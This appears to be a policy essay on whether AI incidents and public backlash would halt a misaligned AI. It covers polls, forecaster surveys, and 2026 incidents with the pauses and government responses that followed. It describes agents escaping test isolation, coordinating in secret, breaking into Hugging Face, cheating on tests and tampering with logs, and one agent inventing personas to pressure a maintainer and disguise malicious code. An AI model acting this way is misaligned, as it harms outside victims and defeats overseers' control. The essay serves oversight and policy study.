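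In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and helping American companies outcompete the world. Fifty-eight percent chose the workers and 20 percent the companies. Even Trump voters preferred the workers, by 50 to 24 percent. This result is weaker evidence about a halt, because the first option included a promise of jobs and health care, while the second described companies profiting as they eliminated American jobs.

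Opinion is more divided when people have to accept falling behind. In the Politico poll, 53 percent of people in both Canada and Britain would let their country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety. But neither country leads the AI race, so they would give up less than Americans would. Nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A Republican president most needs to please these voters, and he could keep a suspect AI running without losing most of them.

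Americans also disagree about working with other countries on AI. In a later Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted from 15 to 18 May 2026, 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate its approach with other countries and 49 percent wanted it to act alone, and the parties differed sharply. A treaty that made China stop too would address the fear of falling behind, but it might still divide voters because it would mean working with other countries.

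### Support for a pause that costs nothing

People answering a poll give up nothing by choosing a pause, and most of the questions above don't mention the downsides of one. The Politico poll mentions the benefits of continuing, but benefits to humanity in general are easier to give up than a job or part of a pension. A pollster who mentioned a falling stock market or a lost lead over China would probably find less support.

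In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed AI development, and 9 percent opposed them. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so many of them would consider a slowdown an advantage. The result therefore shows wide support for standards but doesn't show how much people would sacrifice for them.

Many people who told pollsters they wanted a nuclear freeze still voted for Reagan in 1984, so they evidently cared more about something else. A poll on AI could test how strongly people support a pause by asking whether they would still support it if China refused to join, or if their retirement savings fell by a tenth.

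The lack of detail could also make support look too low, because a general question about AI doesn't mention a suspect system that is helping to design its own successor. After a real emergency, people would know more about both the danger and the drawbacks of acting on it, and today's polls can't show which would affect them more.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters might be better than the general public at judging how governments and companies would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament on risks to humanity in the summer of 2022 and found large disagreements between subject experts and people with good general forecasting records. In April and May 2023, it had 22 people who disagreed about AI discuss their reasons.

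*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) compares the forecasts of a group concerned about AI risk with those of a sceptical group. The concerned group, made up of experts, gave a median estimate of 20 percent for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. They were closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics put the chance of these at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) points out that even some sceptics think AI could eventually cause a catastrophe.

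Another figure attributed to the study, which remains unconfirmed, is that the sceptics would raise their estimate only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent after a series of escalating AI disasters. This looks strange at first, because such disasters should be strong evidence that AI is dangerous. One possible explanation is that the sceptics expect society to respond. A forecaster could divide the risk into two parts:

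risk of catastrophe = chance that society fails to respond × risk if it fails.

Suppose the forecaster starts with a 20 percent chance that society fails to respond and a 0.5 percent risk if it does, which gives 0.10 percent overall. The disasters then make AI look ten times as dangerous, so the risk without a response rises to 5 percent. But they also frighten governments into acting, and the chance of no response falls to 5 percent. The overall risk is now

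5% × 5% = 0.25%.

This forecaster agrees with the objection to AI 2027 and has great confidence in warning shots. But another forecaster could give the same two estimates while expecting no response at all, because they think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone even after several disasters. A reader can't tell from the totals alone which view a forecaster holds, or what kind of response they had in mind, since better engineering could lower the risk without anyone halting an AI.

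Even if the sceptics expect society to respond, that would show only that good forecasters share the objection. They built their track records mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, and they had no comparable AI emergencies to learn from. They also gave these estimates in the spring of 2023, before the incidents of 2026.

Newer research doesn't settle the question. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an automated method to compare the arguments of optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about values. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of experts that FRI set up and surveys repeatedly. In one early survey, the experts gave slow AI progress a 28 percent chance. A commenter objected that they had chosen which of several scenarios would best match reality, and FRI agreed to make this clearer.

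Those forecasts help assess the timing condition, because slower progress would give governments more time to act. A more direct test would be to ask forecasters how likely a government or company is to shut down a particular AI within 90 days of a specified incident. This would separate their estimates of the response from their estimates of the AI's danger, and researchers could use later incidents to check who was right.

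## The AI incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers without being told to. Anthropic and others then disclosed similar incidents. Nobody died, but the public heard about real AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, and executives, officials and voters had a chance to react. This makes 2026 the closest thing so far to a real test of whether warning shots and public backlash would halt a misaligned AI before it took over.

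### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests used agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks on their own, and OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' computers for help with their tasks. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers. They took control of servers there, collected login details and copied some private data.

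OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so they didn't study the earlier warning signs.

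Those signs began in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents crashed an internal service, but the leaders who handled the problem didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. The repairs happened to delete the message board, and OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

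Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July and told the public the next day. Its staff had first noticed the forbidden activity about eight weeks earlier. For most of those eight weeks, the public could not respond because nobody outside OpenAI knew about the activity.

### Other incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security tests. The models don't seem to have been trying to escape. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, which accidentally left the models connected to the internet.

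During a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's real maintainers to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes AISI's account and also describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki in May to exchange messages. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before it told anyone.

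OpenAI revealed six more cases in mid-September, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*. That month it also disclosed that agents had probed US government websites during the summer, including a Medicare portal. In October it described four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

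The incidents at OpenAI were part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had collected 44 cases in which large AI companies' agents escaped from tests, made up results or worked against the people using them. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. That would help with the late disclosures, because the public now usually depends on a company to find and admit its own AI's misbehaviour.

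### Whether the agents went rogue

Whether people should blame the AI itself depends partly on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI (2026) first described the models as intent on getting the answers to their test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports odder behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs.

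The agents gained nothing from this work. Some had read that the scoring program would check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, and many agents had the right answer days before they stopped. The test also encouraged them to take risks, because 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

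Writing in Techdirt, Glyn Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue". He thinks the word treats software as a person, which suits headlines but obscures the real issues. The evidence partly supports him, since the agents were mainly trying to pass a test and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating.

Some of what the agents did went beyond cheating, though. Some abandoned their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. After attacking Hugging Face, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations panel uses that term for a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. OpenAI took more than a week to notice the agents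 in its own systems, but it could still stop them and began to do so the day it noticed.

An agent that attacks a company to improve its test score has a goal that its developers didn't intend, so it is misaligned even if it has no plan to take over. OpenAI accepted this, blaming misalignment as well as weak safeguards, and called the attack a "warning shot". Gwern and Harms expected people to explain such behaviour away, but the company responsible didn't. It still treated misalignment as a fault that engineers could fix with better training, monitoring and isolation. People can therefore blame an AI's goals and still choose to repair it rather than abandon it.

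In other cases the people who set the task deserve much of the blame. In October a research company, Trajectory Labs, told agents to obtain the answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian summary of the incident, says about 40 of them probed the website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test. They sent more than 36,000 requests to a decoy Epoch AI had set up, and tried over 200 times to reach private records. Someone could take this as proof that AI agents are dangerous, or that people shouldn't give them impossible tasks.

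### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI began to act before the public knew that its agents were responsible. On 20 July it shut down the service it used to run training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also quarantined the weights of the model that had driven most of the attack, a research model it had never planned to release. The quarantine came closer to a halt than any other response, because it presumably stopped staff from using the model. OpenAI gave no end date for it in its account. But agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already launched, also took part in the attack, and OpenAI's work on customer products continued.

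The best-known response was OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives no start date for the pause but describes it in the past tense, so it had probably begun by 4 August, at most 24 days after the attack.

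Smaller training runs and other research continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that the pause "did not halt all research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, restarting on 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold began after OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, it lasted at most 39 days.

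It isn't clear how much the attack caused the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI gave both Astra and the attack as reasons for slowing down, but told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Sam Altman, its chief executive, also denied that a single incident had led to the decision, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He said the company was slowing down because several of its best models had shown some misalignment while improving faster than expected. This fits a cumulative effect of incidents better than a single decisive shock.

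OpenAI had to delay research, and it estimates that its expanded monitoring requires about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

On 3 September, 54 days after the attack began, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run so far. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human help. OpenAI restricted the most advanced of these abilities to a small group of testers and released the rest to customers.

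OpenAI justified the release partly with a test based on the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. AISI's test of a pre-release version of Astra was much less reassuring. With OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The two tests measured different things, and the public version of Astra has filters. But a company relying only on its own test would conclude that the new model was safer, and AISI's result did not become public until 25 days after the release.

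### Later pauses and new rules

Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had also halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest training run, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most capable models until 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The pause covered internal deployment, which earlier cases suggest is the hardest part to stop, but it only delayed the work. OpenAI's commercial plans continued during the pause. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's safety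 documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

During the September pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its most advanced models without internet access, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains. The agents now practise on stored copies of web pages.

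Outside experts could check only some of these repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but the groups hadn't verified this.

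OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its authority, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Shelving a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, but OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a product over doubts about alignment, without waiting for another attack.

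One of the new rules may matter more than either pause. When OpenAI's monitors raise their most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that kept Agent-4 running in *AI 2027*, because ambiguous evidence is now grounds for stopping work. However, the rule depends on monitors that agents may learn to evade, and OpenAI can change the rule at any time.

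Company leaders also called for a slower pace across the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match that commitment. Evaluators inside a company could learn of warning signs much sooner than the public did in 2026, but neither company promised to stop anything if the evaluators objected.

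### What governments did

President Trump opposed any slowdown. He told the United Nations on 22 September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A few days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". In 2025 Vice President Vance did not know whether the United States could pause. He has since told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop." Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, quotes this as a sign of political momentum. But Vance was telling the companies to stop themselves, which leaves open what the government would do if they refused.

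On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Four days earlier the United States had announced regular talks with China and a channel for sharing information about AI incidents. The channel could make a joint pause easier to arrange in an emergency, but it doesn't commit either country to one.

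An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating the AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so it can't count as a response to that disclosure.

Members of Congress proposed much stronger measures. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

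The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, announced on 23 September, goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and AI that builds other AI, and give regulators access to companies' systems and staff, so it would also cover AI that companies deploy internally. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Casar promised that nobody would lose access to ChatGPT, which suggests that existing public models would stay in use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had so far done little to restrain the industry.

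A British bill to ban superintelligence met similar resistance. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September, and it would also let the government restrict the resources needed to build superintelligence. More than 70 members of Parliament asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government had also rejected a kill switch. Bills from individual members rarely become law. This one had a second reading scheduled for 13 November but was expected to make little further progress, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

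American states have binding AI laws, but the July attack had little influence on them. New York finalized its law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, in the spring, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Supporters of such laws can cite the incidents to defend them or propose stricter ones, but the timing shows how slowly an ordinary law takes effect, even when legislators pass it before the emergency.

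### The November elections

The midterm elections on 3 November gave voters their first national chance to respond. Democrats won a majority in the House of Representatives, and several of their candidates had campaigned against data centres or the technology industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats the results as a warning to politicians who side with AI companies. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

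Two networks of political donors fought over AI regulation. Public First, which is backed by Anthropic and wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and at least 41 of its 48 candidates won. These totals are weak evidence of public opinion because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) points out. Leading the Future lost some of its more competitive races, including one for a Senate seat in heavily Republican South Carolina.

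AI was only one of several things that hurt Republicans. The President's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* describes voters who were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The results don't show how many people would have voted differently without the July attack.

Local votes on data centres were more direct, and most proposals to restrict the centres passed. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) warns against reading too much into these results, because 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and some only changed approval or zoning rules. The votes still turned public hostility into binding decisions within four months of the attack, but they restrict only new buildings and do nothing about a misaligned AI in an existing data centre.

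The new House takes office on 3 January 2027, 176 days after the attack began. Even then, a Trump veto would stand unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override it. The race ending of *AI 2027* leaves at most 91 days after the leak, so a public backlash that had to work through an election would come far too late.

### How long each response took

The table counts from 11 July, when agents broke into Hugging Face. A company's pause counts as binding because the company can enforce its own shutdown, but it can also end the pause.

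| Response | Date | Days after 11 July | Binding or voluntary | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down its training service | 20 July | 9 | Binding, by the company | Training, until OpenAI cleared each kind of work to resume |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Days after 21 July | At least 11 | Proposal | Nothing |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Probably by 4 August | 24 or fewer | Binding, by the company | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release |
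| Anthropic's pause | By 31 August | 51 or fewer | Binding, by the company | Riskier training environments, for several weeks |
| Sobel bill | 8 September | 59 | Proposal | Nothing |
| Amodei's essay | 12 September | 63 | Voluntary | Nothing |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September | 71 | Binding, by the company | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 23 September | 74 | Proposal | Nothing |
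| US-China incident channel | 25 September | 76 | Voluntary | Nothing |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | By 28 September | 79 or fewer | Binding, by the company | A public release |
| White House Accord | 29 September | 80 | Voluntary | Nothing |
| Local data centre measures | 3 November | 115 | Binding, by local voters | Some new data centres |

OpenAI's second pause began on the same day as the incident that prompted it. It looks slow only because the delay is counted from July.

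### Real pauses or short delays

These responses are encouraging for people who expect warning shots to work. OpenAI shut down a service it needed for training within a day of discovering what its agents had done. Two rival companies paused some of their work during a fierce commercial race, and OpenAI paused again when a much smaller incident showed that its first repairs hadn't been enough. OpenAI also gave up a planned release. In this respect, Barnett and Schubert were right to predict that people would respond to danger instead of carrying on unaware of it.

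OpenAI's two pauses were also short, adding up to about 25 of the 82 days between the attack and 1 October, and neither covered all of its work. Managers chose what to stop, decided when it was safe to continue, and reported most of this afterwards. Nobody outside the company could have kept the training stopped for longer. Midway through those 82 days, OpenAI also released a more capable model than any it had sold before. If a misaligned AI had been hiding its goals, a few weeks of extra monitoring might not have revealed them.

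The incidents show that a company may quickly stop a system that alarms its own staff, but they offer much less support for the idea that public anger would force it to. OpenAI's first shutdown came a day before the public learned that its agents were involved, so backlash can't have caused it. Backlash may have encouraged the later pauses, since OpenAI was facing questions from journalists and legislators. But the bills for a lasting stop had changed nothing by the time training resumed.

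Fear of China also influenced these pauses less than *AI 2027* might lead a reader to expect. OpenAI stopped training twice without waiting for a treaty. It could do so partly because a company can pause for a few weeks without losing its lead, though it might lose that lead if it stopped for a year. Trump's opposition to "brakes" suggests that fear of falling behind would again be a strong objection if somebody proposed a long pause.

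### What a deadlier incident might change

The 2026 incidents are a weak test of how people would respond to a larger shock. The agents stole data and took control of servers but killed nobody, and most of the victims were organizations that could repair the damage. Opinion polls showed no sudden change after July. Voters who heard that agents had cheated on a test had little reason to fear for their families. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second crash, and an AI that killed hundreds of people might bring a similarly fast response.

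A deadlier incident could also be harder to respond to. OpenAI lost very little when it quarantined a research model that no customer used. If the dangerous system were running in hospitals and banks, switching it off could cause a second emergency. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that some American banks are limiting what their agents can reach and how long they can run, and that some of these banks are planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. Such plans make a halt easier to accept, because the people ordering it know that essential services will continue.

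The July agents were also unusually easy to investigate because they left tens of thousands of messages. In their written reasoning, they often described what they were doing and even acknowledged that it was unauthorized. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. An AI that could do far more damage might also be better at concealing its reasoning, so investigators could have less evidence of what caused a disaster.
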